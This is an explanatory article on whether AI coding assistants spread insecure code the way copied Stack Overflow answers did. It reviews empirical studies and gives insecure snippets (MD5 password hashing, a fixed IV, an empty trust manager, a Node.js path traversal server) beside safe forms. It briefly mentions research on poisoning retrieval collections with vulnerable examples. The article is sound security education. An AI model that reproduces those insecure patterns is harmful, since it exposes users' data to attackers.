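# Do AI coding assistants spread insecure code as copied forum answers did?

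## What does it mean for a source of code to spread an insecure pattern?

Programmers who need to encrypt a file or store a password usually find a few lines of code that already do the job and fit them into the new program. If those lines contain a weakness, the new program has it too. An *insecure pattern* is a recurring way of writing code that leaves a weakness an attacker can exploit, such as inserting text typed by a user directly into a database query. The pattern *propagates* when it reappears in new code because the writer followed the old code.

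For more than a decade, developers usually found such lines on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer website. They now get much of their code from *assistants*, tools built on a language model that suggest or write code on request, and from *coding agents*, assistants that read a project, edit its files and run commands over many steps by themselves. The models were trained partly on the same public code that people used to copy by hand, so they may reproduce its flaws.

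### From a forum answer to a program

On Stack Overflow, users post questions and others post answers, which readers vote up or down. The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Many answers include an explanation and a *snippet*, a short piece of example code. In December 2017, the site had over 13 million answered questions and 8 million registered users (Baltes, 2018). Its readers face a "build or borrow" choice between solving a problem themselves and copying and adapting a solution.

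Many visitors to Stack Overflow copy from it. The company logged every copy command on the site for two weeks and counted 40.6 million (Stack Overflow, 2021). One visitor in four copied something within five minutes of opening a question. The asker's acceptance of an answer did little to limit what people copied, since 52.4% of the copies from answers came from answers that had not been accepted. Visitors also copied from code blocks more than ten times as often as from the surrounding text, where a warning would usually appear. The company did not record the copied text or what became of it, so these figures don't show how much code ended up in finished software.

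Developers often paste a snippet without recording where it came from. *Attribution Required*, a study of Stack Overflow code in projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, found no attribution for at least two thirds of the copied Java snippets. If someone later corrects the answer, the owner of an unattributed copy has no link to the correction. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, traced insecure snippets into published Android apps.

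### From public code to a model's output

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, throughout an enormous body of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later training rewards answers that people prefer or that pass automatic tests. To write code, the finished model produces a token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. Its output depends on what tended to follow similar text in training, and it does not retrieve stored snippets.

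The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the data used to train one coding model, about 10.6 trillion tokens in total. The code portion combines files from public repositories (the folders in which projects keep their code), web pages containing code, and synthetic code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that insecure patterns are common in public repositories.

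Models seldom repeat individual functions from their training data. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the opening lines of functions they had been trained on, and gave the same lines to versions of the models from before that training round. The later versions reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions almost word for word when the earlier versions did not. They reproduced between 0.3% and 3.4% in different wording with the same behaviour, which the researchers established by running the original and generated code on the same inputs. This second kind of repetition was more common when the training data contained many variants of the same logic.

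Those small percentages don't set an upper limit on how often a model writes a common flaw, because a model can spread a pattern without reproducing anybody's snippet. The researchers deliberately excluded functions that the earlier version could also produce, and both versions would produce a very widespread bad habit.

An old flaw can reach a model's output by three routes: its training data, pages the tool retrieves while it works, and code already in the project.

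Retrieval means that the tool searches the web or a collection of examples and adds what it finds to the model's input. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) treats this as a separate danger from training data. Cleaning up a training set does not remove insecure code from pages the tool fetches later. In experiments with vulnerable code in the searchable collection, *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) found that supplying three examples instead of one generally raised the rate of vulnerable output. When the examples were less relevant to the request, the models relied more on what they had learned in training.

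Retrieval can also give a model the warnings in a forum discussion, which a person leaves behind by copying only the code block. In a case from *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (2026), a model wrote a web application that used a risky call to pass commands to the operating system. The tool then fetched a Stack Overflow discussion in which users warned against that call, and the model rewrote the code without it.

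The project route matters most for coding agents. An agent reads a project's files to learn how the project works, and their contents become part of the model's input, along with the developer's request. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that flaws in those files make flaws in the new code more likely.

A forum answer can reach an AI assistant's users in more than one way. OpenAI planned both to improve its models with Stack Overflow's content and to show that content inside ChatGPT (*API Partnership with Stack Overflow*, 2024). This makes it hard to tell where a particular flaw came from. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) reports that models asked for a Python encryption function returned code with hard-coded keys and an outdated encryption mode, and attributes these flaws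 to the training data. That explanation is plausible, but the output alone cannot prove it.

### Two insecure patterns and their safe forms

A website should not store its users' passwords. It should store the result of putting each password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse. At login the site hashes whatever the user typed and compares the two results. The common mistake is to choose a fast function such as MD5:

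```python
# Insecure: a fast hash, no salt
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()

# Safe: a deliberately slow hash with a random salt
stored = bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt())
```

According to MITRE's *CWE-916*, a thief with the stored hashes can guess passwords offline, hash each guess and look for a match, and a fast hash function on modern hardware allows enormous numbers of guesses. Functions such as bcrypt, scrypt and PBKDF2 make each guess take more computing resources, and developers can increase that amount as computers improve. The salt is a random value hashed with the password so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

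Even careful sources can publish insecure examples. The "good code" example in the January 2026 version of that MITRE entry still used MD5, with the fixed text "SaltGoesHere" as the salt. A note underneath warned that MD5 is no longer secure, but anyone who copied the code and skipped the note copied the weakness too.

The second pattern concerns encryption. A cipher such as AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and in the mode called CBC it mixes each block of the message with the previous block of encrypted text. The first block has no predecessor, so the program supplies a starting value, the *initialization vector* or IV:

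```python
# Insecure: sixteen zero bytes, the same for every message
iv = bytes(16)
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)

# Safe: sixteen fresh random bytes for each message
iv = os.urandom(16)
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv)
```

MITRE's *CWE-329* gives the rule as C₀ = IV and Cᵢ = E(Mᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁), where M₁, M₂ and so on are the blocks of the message, C₁, C₂ and so on are the encrypted blocks, E is encryption under the secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. If the IV never changes, C₁ depends only on M₁ and the key. Two messages with the same first block then have the same first encrypted block, so an eavesdropper can see that they begin the same way. An attacker who can get the system to encrypt chosen text can also test guesses against an intercepted message. A new random IV for each message prevents this. The IV need not be secret, so the program can send it with the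 message. MITRE's *CWE-1204*, which covers weak IVs generally, includes among its real cases ZeroLogon, a serious attack on Windows networks that exploited an all-zero IV in a different mode.

In both pairs, the insecure version works. Users can log in and messages decrypt correctly, so a developer who tests only whether the program works sees no difference between the versions.

### Why two counts of the same flaw disagree

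The labels above come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of weakness that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A CWE number identifies a kind of mistake, wherever it occurs. CWE-89, for instance, is the database-query flaw. The numbers form a hierarchy, so two researchers can file the same line of code under different numbers. For example, CWE-329 falls under CWE-1204, which falls under a still broader entry for poor randomness.

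Researchers mostly find weaknesses in one of two ways. The first, *static analysis*, uses a program to check code without running it. A simple scanner looks for calls it has rules against, while a more elaborate one follows data from where outside input enters to where it could do harm. Static analysis takes few resources, is repeatable, and reaches parts of a program that no test exercises, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) observes, but it raises false alarms and misses flaws that only a concrete input exposes. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that on model-written code, the results of two popular scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, frequently differ from the judgments of human experts.

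An *exploit test* runs the program and attacks it. A successful attack shows that the program has the weakness, but if the attack fails, the program may still be open to another one. Sun and colleagues point out that tests cannot try every malicious input.

Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, applied both methods to one body of code. They searched GitHub for a faulty way of writing a small web server that lets visitors read private files outside the public folder. Static analysis flagged 8,397 samples. Of these, 3,908 would not run automatically, and attacks succeeded on 1,756 of the remaining 4,489. The true number of vulnerable samples probably lies between 1,756 and 8,397, because when the researchers manually started 30 popular projects that had failed to run automatically, 9 proved vulnerable.

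Scanners can also miss real flaws. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) used a language model to look for weaknesses in 654 Python files in which two scanners had found nothing, and then to attack them. The model demonstrated exploitable flaws in 83 of the files. Nine files had weak password hashing (CWE-916), which neither scanner reported anywhere in the collection. Most of the 83 came from a set of deliberately risky programs, and the same model proposed and confirmed each flaw, so the proportion is weak evidence about everyday code. But the result does show that a clean scan and a failed attack are different kinds of evidence, so a 20% flaw rate from a scanner and a 20% rate from exploit tests do not mean that the code is equally insecure.

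### Counting the copies

Comparing a forum with an assistant takes more than a flaw rate. The number of insecure copies a source puts into software is

**Insecure copies = N × r × k**

N is the number of tasks the source serves, r is the share of the code it offers that is insecure, and k is the share of that insecure code that developers keep without fixing. The source then produces r × k insecure copies per task and N × r × k in total. A source *amplifies* a pattern if it raises the number of insecure copies and *dampens* it if it lowers that number. Which it does may depend on whether one counts copies per task or in total.

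The figures in this example are invented:

| Source | N | r | k | Copies per task | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 240 |
| Assistant | 3,000 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 405 |

The assistant offers insecure code half as often as the forum. Its users catch a smaller share of the flaws, but it still leaves 44% fewer uncaught flaws per task. Because it serves three times as many tasks, though, its total number of uncaught flaws is 69% higher. At these rates, the assistant's total exceeds the forum's once it handles more than about 1,780 tasks.

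Whether the assistant increases the total amount of insecure code depends on whether developers would have done the extra 2,000 tasks without it. If they would not have, all 165 additional copies are a net increase. If they would have written the code by hand and left a flaw in 10% of those tasks, the total would have been 240 + 200 = 440, which is more than the assistant's 405. The two totals would be equal if developers left a flaw in 8.25% of the hand-written tasks.

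Studies seldom measure all of these quantities, and r needs particular care. It should weight each snippet by how often people copy it. The most popular answer in Stack Overflow's copying data was copied 11,829 times in two weeks, but counting posts would give it the same weight as an answer nobody read. r also depends on what researchers count as insecure. Fischer and colleagues labelled fixed IVs insecure, but not code that fell short of best practice without being easy to exploit. A stricter rule would have given a higher r for the same forum.

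The total also leaves out *concentration*, meaning how many of the copies share the same flaw, so that one attack works on all of them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the forum's 240 copies are split evenly among 40 flaws, while 300 of the assistant's 405 copies share one flaw. One method of attack would then work on 6 programs with the forum's code and on 300 with the assistant's.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that models trained on similar data share roughly the same flaws, so switching to a rival assistant might not add much variety. But forums also concentrate flaws when thousands of people copy one popular answer. The 1,756 cases that Akhoundali and colleagues confirmed were all versions of a single pattern.

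When many projects contain the same flaw, defenders can benefit too, since one search finds all the copies and one kind of repair fixes them. Akhoundali and colleagues used a language model to produce working patches for 1,600 of their cases. They sent full reports to 464 projects, and 63 fixed the flaw.

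## How did insecure forum answers reach production apps?

Fischer and colleagues compared the Android posts on Stack Overflow as of March 2016 with 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play. Snippets are posted as source code, but apps are distributed in compiled form, so the researchers couldn't simply search the apps for a snippet's text. They had to identify the security-related snippets, decide which were insecure, and convert both snippets and apps into a form that a program could compare.

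### Finding and labelling the snippets

The site held 818,572 Android questions with 1,165,350 answers. The researchers kept the snippets that called a security library, which is ready-made code for encryption, secure connections, certificates or logins. Because snippets are fragments, a short name such as `Configuration` can refer to a security library or an ordinary one, so the researchers used a tool called JavaBaker to work out from the surrounding code which library each name belonged to. This left 3,834 distinct snippets, 2,474 from questions and 1,360 from answers.

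Two reviewers read all 1,360 answer snippets, and a third helped settle their disagreements. They labelled 420 of them, or 31%, insecure. The rate varied by topic. It was 64% for the 431 snippets about encrypted connections, 84% for the 189 about encrypting data with a secret key, and 4% for the 392 that computed hashes. Some of the insecure secret-key snippets were under five lines long and selected the AES cipher without specifying a mode. Java then defaults to ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically. Others had keys written into the code, such as "ThisIsSecretEncryptionKey".

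To classify the question snippets, the researchers trained a support vector machine on the labelled answers. They represented each snippet as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each word or symbol. That number measured how often the word or symbol occurs in the snippet, scaled down if it also occurs in many others. Training then found a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that w·x + b was positive for insecure snippets and negative for secure ones, with as wide a gap between the groups as the data allowed. A word that occurs mostly in insecure snippets raises the total, regardless of what the code does.

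In the best of five test rounds, the classifier labelled 246 of 272 snippets correctly. It missed 19 of the 84 insecure ones and wrongly flagged 7 of the 188 secure ones. It flagged 741 snippets in the questions as insecure, which brought the total to 1,161, or 30% of the collection.

### Matching them to compiled apps

A tool for analysing incomplete programs filled in the missing pieces of the snippets. It succeeded with 85% of those from answers and 67% of those from questions. For every method (a named block of code that does one job), the researchers then built a *program dependency graph*, which records which instructions use the results of which others. Renaming a variable or swapping two unrelated lines leaves this graph unchanged. They reduced each independent part of a graph to a list of counts, such as how many instructions of each type it contains, and compared the list from a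 snippet, X, with a list from an app, Y:

**J(X, Y) = Σ min(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) / Σ max(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)**

Identical lists score 1. For example, the invented lists (6, 3, 2) and (6, 3, 3) score 11/12, or about 0.92, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.91. Short snippets can share a graph by coincidence, so the researchers also required the app's method to contain every fixed value in the snippet, such as a key or the name of a cipher, and every call to a security library. The count would therefore have missed a pasted snippet if the developer had changed its hard-coded key.

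The search found security-related snippets from Stack Overflow in 200,672 apps (15.4% of the total). Of those, 196,403 (97.9%) contained at least one insecure snippet. The affected apps included 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical ones.

| Topic | Insecure share of answer snippets | Apps with an insecure match | Apps with a secure match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections (TLS) | 64% | 183,268 | 441 |
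| Secret-key encryption | 84% | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random numbers | 97% | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Public-key encryption | 22% | 114 | 698 |
| Hashes | 4% | 14 | 4,012 |

The 97.9% is a share of apps, and one insecure snippet is enough for an app to count as insecure, even if its other snippets are secure. About 74,000 apps contained a secure snippet, so roughly 70,000 must have contained both kinds. The percentage excludes another large group of apps, which matched snippets that used a security library for a harmless purpose, such as hashing data to keep it organised. The researchers' classifier had labelled these snippets secure. Including these apps would have raised the number with any match to more than 500,000 and lowered the insecure share to below 39%.

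The first row of the table needs a different caution, because Android checks certificates properly by default. An app that keeps the default needs no pasted code, so it doesn't match any snippet. Almost everyone who pasted code in this category was changing a safe setting.

### The empty trust manager

When an app opens an HTTPS connection, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. The app should confirm that a recognised authority signed the certificate, that it hasn't expired and that it names the right server. A component called a *trust manager* decides whether to accept the certificate, and a developer can replace the standard one with something like this:

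```java
// Insecure: accepts any certificate from anyone
new X509TrustManager() {
    public void checkClientTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) { }
    public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) { }
    public X509Certificate[] getAcceptedIssuers() { return null; }
}
```

The method `checkServerTrusted` is supposed to raise an error when something is wrong with the certificate. An empty method never raises one. The app still encrypts its traffic, but it may be doing so for an attacker who sits between the phone and the real server and presents their own certificate.

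The snippet is attractive because it makes certificate errors go away. Fischer and colleagues cite earlier interviews with developers, some of whom had switched off the checks while testing and forgotten to switch them back on. Every custom trust manager among the hand-labelled answers was empty, and none performed the stricter checking that would justify writing one.

A single snippet with an empty trust manager matched 180,388 apps, 92% of all the apps with an insecure match. The other insecure snippets together matched 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of the collection, compared with about one app in seven when the empty trust manager is included. The most common insecure snippet for secret-key encryption used AES in ECB mode and matched 18,000 apps.

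### What a match proves

A match for the trust manager is good evidence that an app has the flaw, but poor evidence that its developer copied the code. An empty method has no instructions, so its graph is empty and can't be compared. The researchers instead looked for empty methods with the three names in the code above. But Java dictates those names, so two developers who each decided to switch off the check would produce the same match even if they had never seen each other's work or Stack Overflow.

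It is also unclear which way the code was copied, and some snippets may have gone from apps to the forum. Of the 200,672 apps, 198,347 matched a snippet from a question and only 40,786 matched one from an answer. Fischer and colleagues trained their classifier on answers partly because they assumed that people copy answers more than questions. People who ask questions often paste in code they already have, which may come from a tutorial, a colleague or an app already on sale.

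The researchers acknowledged that both Stack Overflow and the apps could have gotten the code from some other site. They argued that Stack Overflow was the more likely source because developers relied on it heavily and its more-viewed snippets appeared in more apps. Among the insecure answer snippets they found in apps, the quarter with the most matches averaged 11,915 views, compared with 7,805 for the quarter with the fewest. That is consistent with copying, but a common problem would also produce both many page views and many apps with the same bad solution. The number of apps can also overstate how often developers pasted the code, since one paste into a shared library reaches every app that bundles it.

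Interviews provide more direct evidence that some of the copying happened. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) mention interviews with Android developers who had made their apps open to interception by pasting code from Stack Overflow. Neither interviews nor code matching can show what those developers would have written without the forum.

### An experiment with four sources of help

*You Get Where You're Looking for* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2016) addressed that question with a laboratory experiment, which Acar and colleagues described again in their 2017 article. They recruited 54 people with Android experience, 89% of them students, and assigned them in rotation to four groups. One group could consult only Stack Overflow, another only Google's official Android documentation, and another only two books. The last group could use the books and anything on the web.

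Everyone received the same unfinished app and four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each:

- switch a connection to HTTPS although the server's certificate names a different address;
- let other apps by the same developer, but nobody else's, call one of the app's services;
- store the user's login name and password on the phone;
- make a button dial a support number without asking for an unnecessary permission.

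Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked, and the researchers had checked that every source contained a secure one. They did not mention security in the instructions. Afterwards they tested whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
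| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Books | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |

The Stack Overflow group solved 67% of its tasks and the documentation group 40%. Each group produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group produced 14 more working solutions than the documentation group, and insecure solutions accounted for the whole difference. People usually summarise the experiment by saying that Stack Overflow produced working but less secure code. More precisely, the forum seems to have turned failures into insecure working solutions in this experiment, without changing the number of secure ones.

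How much harm that does depends on what developers do when their code doesn't work. In the laboratory, they stopped when time ran out. At work, they keep looking, and the free-choice group gives some idea of where. Its members read more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow, but as the deadline approached they often pasted a snippet from the forum. Their results were closer to the Stack Overflow group's, and the difference in security between those two groups could have been chance (p = 0.07). The group using books did best overall, but only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

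One participant recognized the danger, saying "I know this is a very bad idea," but used the snippet anyway. More often, participants thinking aloud did not mention security at all. This happened in 79% of the tasks, and only four participants searched for "secure" or "security". Professional experience made little difference to security. The 14 participants who worked or had recently worked as programmers finished slightly more tasks, but on average 69% of their working solutions were secure, compared with 66% for everyone else.

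The sample was small, and the researchers chose the tasks because Android developers often get them wrong. The 49% insecure rate in the Stack Overflow group therefore applies to error-prone tasks done under time pressure, not to programming in general.

### Why votes did not remove the bad answers

Acar and colleagues also examined the discussions their participants had opened. Of the 41 relevant to the tasks, 20 contained code a developer could paste and run. Ten of these had only insecure code, and just three of those ten included any discussion of the consequences. Another seven had only secure code, and the remaining three had both.

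Programmers' votes don't reliably push insecure answers down the site's rankings, because people vote for answers they find useful, and an insecure snippet that solves the problem is useful to someone who only wants the error to disappear. Researchers from Virginia Tech, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Texas at San Antonio studied this issue in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* They concluded, as ADTmag (2019) reported it, that relying on the site's answers can leave developers "wandering around alone in a software security minefield".

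Fischer and colleagues found that secure answers averaged a score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4, a difference too small to help developers choose between them. The insecure answers also had nearly twice as many views. Warnings didn't help much either. In a separate comparison of insecure answers, those with a security warning averaged a score of 15.5, and those without one averaged 6.2. Snippets with warnings also appeared in more apps, and the trust manager that matched 180,388 apps had warnings in the comments beneath it.

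The figures show that insecure snippets reached apps on a large scale despite warnings in the comments. They don't show that warnings encourage copying, because a page with many visitors collects more votes, more copies and more comments, including critical ones. Acar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their small sample, where discussions that covered security had more votes than those that didn't.

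Readers might also trust an answer because the asker accepted it or because its writer has a high reputation score. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated several earlier studies with newer copies of the site's data and found that neither signal was much help in identifying secure code. For Python, users with high and low reputations were about equally likely to post insecure code. For C and C++, reputation had an extremely small effect. Accepted answers were insecure about as often as other answers, both in the original study of C, C++ and Android code and in the repeat.

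Stack Overflow users did notice problems. Jallow and Bugiel used a text classifier to find comments and edits about security, and it identified such comments on 3,128,208 posts. Only 98,139 of those posts, about 3%, had also received an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share of repaired posts must be higher, because most code edits had no description and many of the comments may not have reported a flaw, but the gap is still very wide. Stack Overflow had no separate security score to alert readers who copied only the code. *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021) also points out that most developers start from Google's results, so not all of them chose from the whole discussion.

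### C++ snippets in GitHub projects

The Android studies cover one language and mostly one kind of library. For *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (2019), Verdi, Sami and colleagues manually reviewed the code in 1,325 C++ answers whose web addresses appeared in files on GitHub, which usually means that a developer had credited the answer in a comment.

The study reported 72,483 snippets, but only 2,056 were distinct, because the database stores a new copy of the code whenever somebody edits the surrounding text. Reviewers marked 498 of the distinct snippets as suspicious and, after a more careful reading, confirmed that 99 of them, in 69 answers, were vulnerable. The whole process took 868 hours. About 5% of the distinct snippets were therefore vulnerable. Dividing 99 by 72,483 gives a rate that is far too low because it counts the repeats.

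One of the 99 generates a random string by picking each character from an array. The array holds 62 letters and digits plus a null character, which marks the end of a string in C. The code can pick the null too, so the result occasionally has one in the middle, and any program that reads the string stops reading there. A developer who tests the function a few times will probably see nothing wrong.

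Some of the flaws were less clear. The most frequent category was "bad coding practices", and the list included failures to check whether the system had granted a request for memory. The three main reviewers agreed only modestly before discussing their decisions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A larger group then discussed the cases and settled them by majority vote. Many of these weaknesses would be hard to exploit, whereas Fischer and colleagues had counted only code that was definitely vulnerable.

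Verdi and colleagues then traced the snippets to GitHub, where 2,859 files linked to one of the 69 answers. Their abstract describes these as projects that reused the vulnerable code, but a link doesn't establish that a file contains the flawed lines. The developer may have copied another part of the answer, corrected the code or only cited the answer as an explanation. The researchers also searched the files for sequences of words typical of each flaw, a method that was right about 79% of the time in their test, and found 287 likely copies. Developers had corrected the flaw in 34 of these, and the other 253 were still vulnerable.

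The researchers sent 174 reports to the projects and received 15 replies. Nobody disputed the flaws. Two developers said they had fixed the code after the report, and eight preferred to leave it alone, arguing that their software would never be exposed to the internet.

### When the answer changes and the copy does not

A pasted snippet doesn't change when the forum answer it came from is edited. Jallow and Bugiel describe a C or C++ snippet that was posted in January 2013 with three weaknesses. All three remained for years, but by July 2020 an edit had removed two of them. Anyone who copied the code before that edit still has all three unless they have since updated it. An earlier study by Jallow and colleagues found that developers who don't track updates to a snippet miss its security fixes.

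Research on Stack Overflow also goes out of date, because each study describes the site at one point in time. Jallow and Bugiel reviewed 42 security studies and tried to repeat six of them with data from 2022 or 2023. Four of the six gave significantly different results.

The results changed in both directions. The share of Python questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% in the original study to 4.9% in the repeat. In a study of C and C++, the number of snippets found to have weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254 when the study was repeated. The original C and C++ study had also concluded that editing tends to make code safer, with improvements in 30% to 42% of weak snippets, depending on how often people had revised them. In the repeat, the range was 3% to 7%.

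Some of the increase in the C and C++ figures presumably comes from a change in tools rather than a decline in the site's quality, because Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the static analysis tool that reports more problems. They also dropped an outdated program that the original study had used to identify C and C++ code. In another repeat, they tested DICOS, a program that flags insecure posts based on how their code and discussion have changed over time. In the original DICOS study, 91% of the flagged posts were insecure. On the newer data, with some bugs in the program fixed, only 11% were. DICOS flagged a larger share of posts than before, but with so many false alarms, that increase is very weak evidence of any change in the forum.

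Fischer and colleagues' labels were still mostly accurate in 2023. Jallow and Bugiel could not rebuild the original software, so they did not classify new snippets or search the apps again, but they found 2,370 of the labelled snippets on the site, including 687 labelled insecure. Between 2016 and 2023, edits made nine of those 687 secure. Developers who had copied these snippets and checked for corrections would almost never have found one. Over the same period, the site gained 24,767 answers on related topics, an increase of 88%, and Jallow and Bugiel think the number of vulnerable snippets probably grew too.

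### What this means for r and k

The insecure share of the code a source offers, r, varied widely across these studies. It was 31% for Android answers that called a security library and about 5% for C++ answers that someone had credited on GitHub. Among the Android answers, it ranged from 4% for hashes to 97% for random numbers. Stack Overflow therefore has no single r, and a fair comparison with an assistant has to use the same tasks and the same definition of insecure. None of these values weights snippets by how often people copied them. Acar and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because its participants had opened the discussions. Of the 20 discussions with usable code, half offered only insecure code.

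Researchers know less about k, the share of insecure code that developers keep without fixing, because nobody recorded the snippets that developers read and rejected. Verdi and colleagues' figures give 253 out of 287, or 88%. That is probably too high, since a developer who rewrote the flawed lines while pasting would often have left nothing for the search to find. But it could also be too low, because the sample includes only developers who credited their source, and they may be more careful than most. The laboratory experiment measured something close to r × k, and 17 of its 35 working solutions were insecure. If about half the code on offer was also insecure, participants can't have caught many of the flaws.

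The evidence also leans toward Java and cryptography. Of the 42 studies that Jallow and Bugiel reviewed, 26 examined Java, and the largest measurements concern cryptography and certificates on Android. Those are small subjects on the forum, which had 7,554 questions tagged with both Java and SSL, the older name for TLS, and 128,083 tagged with Java and Spring, a popular toolkit for building web applications. Cryptographic mistakes are convenient to study because a program can find the relevant code by the names of the libraries that code calls. Whether a database query or file request is dangerous usually depends on where its text came from, which a short snippet often doesn't show. The file-server flaw that Akhoundali and colleagues traced across GitHub belongs to this less-studied group.

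## Do models reproduce the insecure snippets that forums spread?

The best-documented case is the file-server flaw that Akhoundali and colleagues traced across GitHub. The faulty code was public by 2010, spread through Stack Overflow, documentation and programming courses, and later appeared in most of the programs that eight chatbots wrote for the researchers. Its route from page to page is fairly clear, but it is less clear that the chatbots wrote it because of those pages.

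### A flaw that testers declared safe

The code is a small web server for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript outside the browser. It takes the path from a visitor's request, joins it to the name of the public folder and sends back whatever file it finds there:

```javascript
// Insecure: the requested path can lead out of the folder
http.createServer((request, response) => {
    const requested = url.parse(request.url).pathname;
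    const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), requested);
    response.end(fs.readFileSync(filename));
}).listen(8080);
```

Suppose the program runs in the folder `/home/myapp`. A request for `/photo.jpg` returns `/home/myapp/photo.jpg`, as the developer intended. But `..` in a path means "go up one folder", and `path.join` resolves the dots after combining the two parts. A request for `/../../etc/passwd` therefore returns `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the machine's user accounts. Security researchers call this weakness path traversal (CWE-22). It lets an attacker read any file the server program can read, including one that exposes the program's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.

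One repair is to refuse any path that contains two dots in a row:

```javascript
// Safe: check the path before joining it
if (requested.includes("..")) {
    response.statusCode = 403;
    return response.end();
}
```

The oldest copy the researchers found was in a 2010 post on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing short pieces of code. Users had starred it 543 times. In 2012, a commenter said the code was vulnerable. Someone repeated the warning in 2014, but another user tested the code and replied that it was safe. After another warning in 2018, a user insisted that the person who gave it had misunderstood.

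By 2015, the code was in Mozilla's documentation for web developers, and it stayed there until 2022. It reached Stack Overflow in late 2015, in an answer that users edited several times without removing the flaw. That page has more than 758,000 views. In 2016, the pattern appeared under a second question, where a developer suspected a weakness but couldn't demonstrate it. Several Node.js courses also taught it. The number of new vulnerable projects on GitHub rose until 2017 and again from 2019, when a popular free course came out. These dates are consistent with copying but don't link any project to a particular page.

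The people who called the code safe had usually tested it in a browser or with curl, a command-line tool for sending web requests. Both resolve the dots in the path before sending the request, so the server receives a request for `/etc/passwd`, looks for `/home/myapp/etc/passwd` and finds nothing. Curl sends the path as typed only if the user adds `--path-as-is`, which an attacker can easily do. Nobody on Stack Overflow posted a working attack, which would have settled the argument. The discussion reached the wrong answer, unlike the comments under the Android trust manager, which were correct even though people copied that code anyway. A model trained on the whole page would have learned from both the warnings and the reassurances.

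The researchers searched GitHub for files containing five terms typical of the code to find out how far it had spread. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so their program added search words to split large result sets, and it collected 41,870 files. The program attacked a server by putting a file with random contents outside the server's public folder and requesting it. A plain string of `../` was enough in 1,749 of the 1,756 successful attacks. For 484 projects, the program could also crash the server by requesting an endless file, which the server tried to load into memory.

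Only 14% of the projects that received full details repaired the flaw. The researchers privately contacted 31 popular projects, and 13 of them fixed the code. Another 433 projects received a public pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept, and 50 of them fixed it. Some owners replied that they used the server only for development or testing. People can still copy the unrepaired code, and AI companies can still collect it as training data.

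### What the chatbots wrote

Akhoundali and colleagues then asked eight chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and several modes of Copilot, to write a file server without third-party libraries. They made each request ten times per chatbot and attacked the resulting programs.

| Request | Vulnerable programs, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| No mention of security | 76 (95%) |
| Follow-up request to make that program secure | 42 (52.5%) |
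| Request for a secure server from the start | 56 (70%) |

GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode produced vulnerable code every time. Among the other chatbots' programs, 22 of 60 were vulnerable after the follow-up request, and 36 of 60 were vulnerable when the prompt asked for security from the start. Much newer models have replaced these chatbots, so the figures don't describe current ones. The task was also harder than most developers would set, because it excluded ready-made libraries that check paths.

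More recent tests of similar tasks had mixed results. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) still found path traversal. Some generated programs didn't check the file name at all, and others checked only that it had the expected extension, which doesn't stop a request for a file of that type in another folder. Invicti, which sells security scanners, reported a more favourable result in *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025). It had various models write 20,656 web applications, and its researcher saw far fewer path traversal and database-query flaws than expected, especially from larger models. That impression came from automated scans full of false alarms and a manual review of a few dozen applications, so it isn't a measured rate. Neither test repeated the chatbot requests, so they don't show how often a current model would fail them.

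### Three explanations for the same line of code

Akhoundali and colleagues concluded that the widespread pattern had "contaminated" the chatbots, which is one possible explanation. A model could produce the vulnerable line in three ways. It might have memorized a particular program and repeated it, or learned from many different examples that Node.js file servers usually look like this. It might also have written the shortest code that satisfies the request, as a programmer who had never seen the pattern could do. In that case, the forum may have had nothing to do with the flaw.

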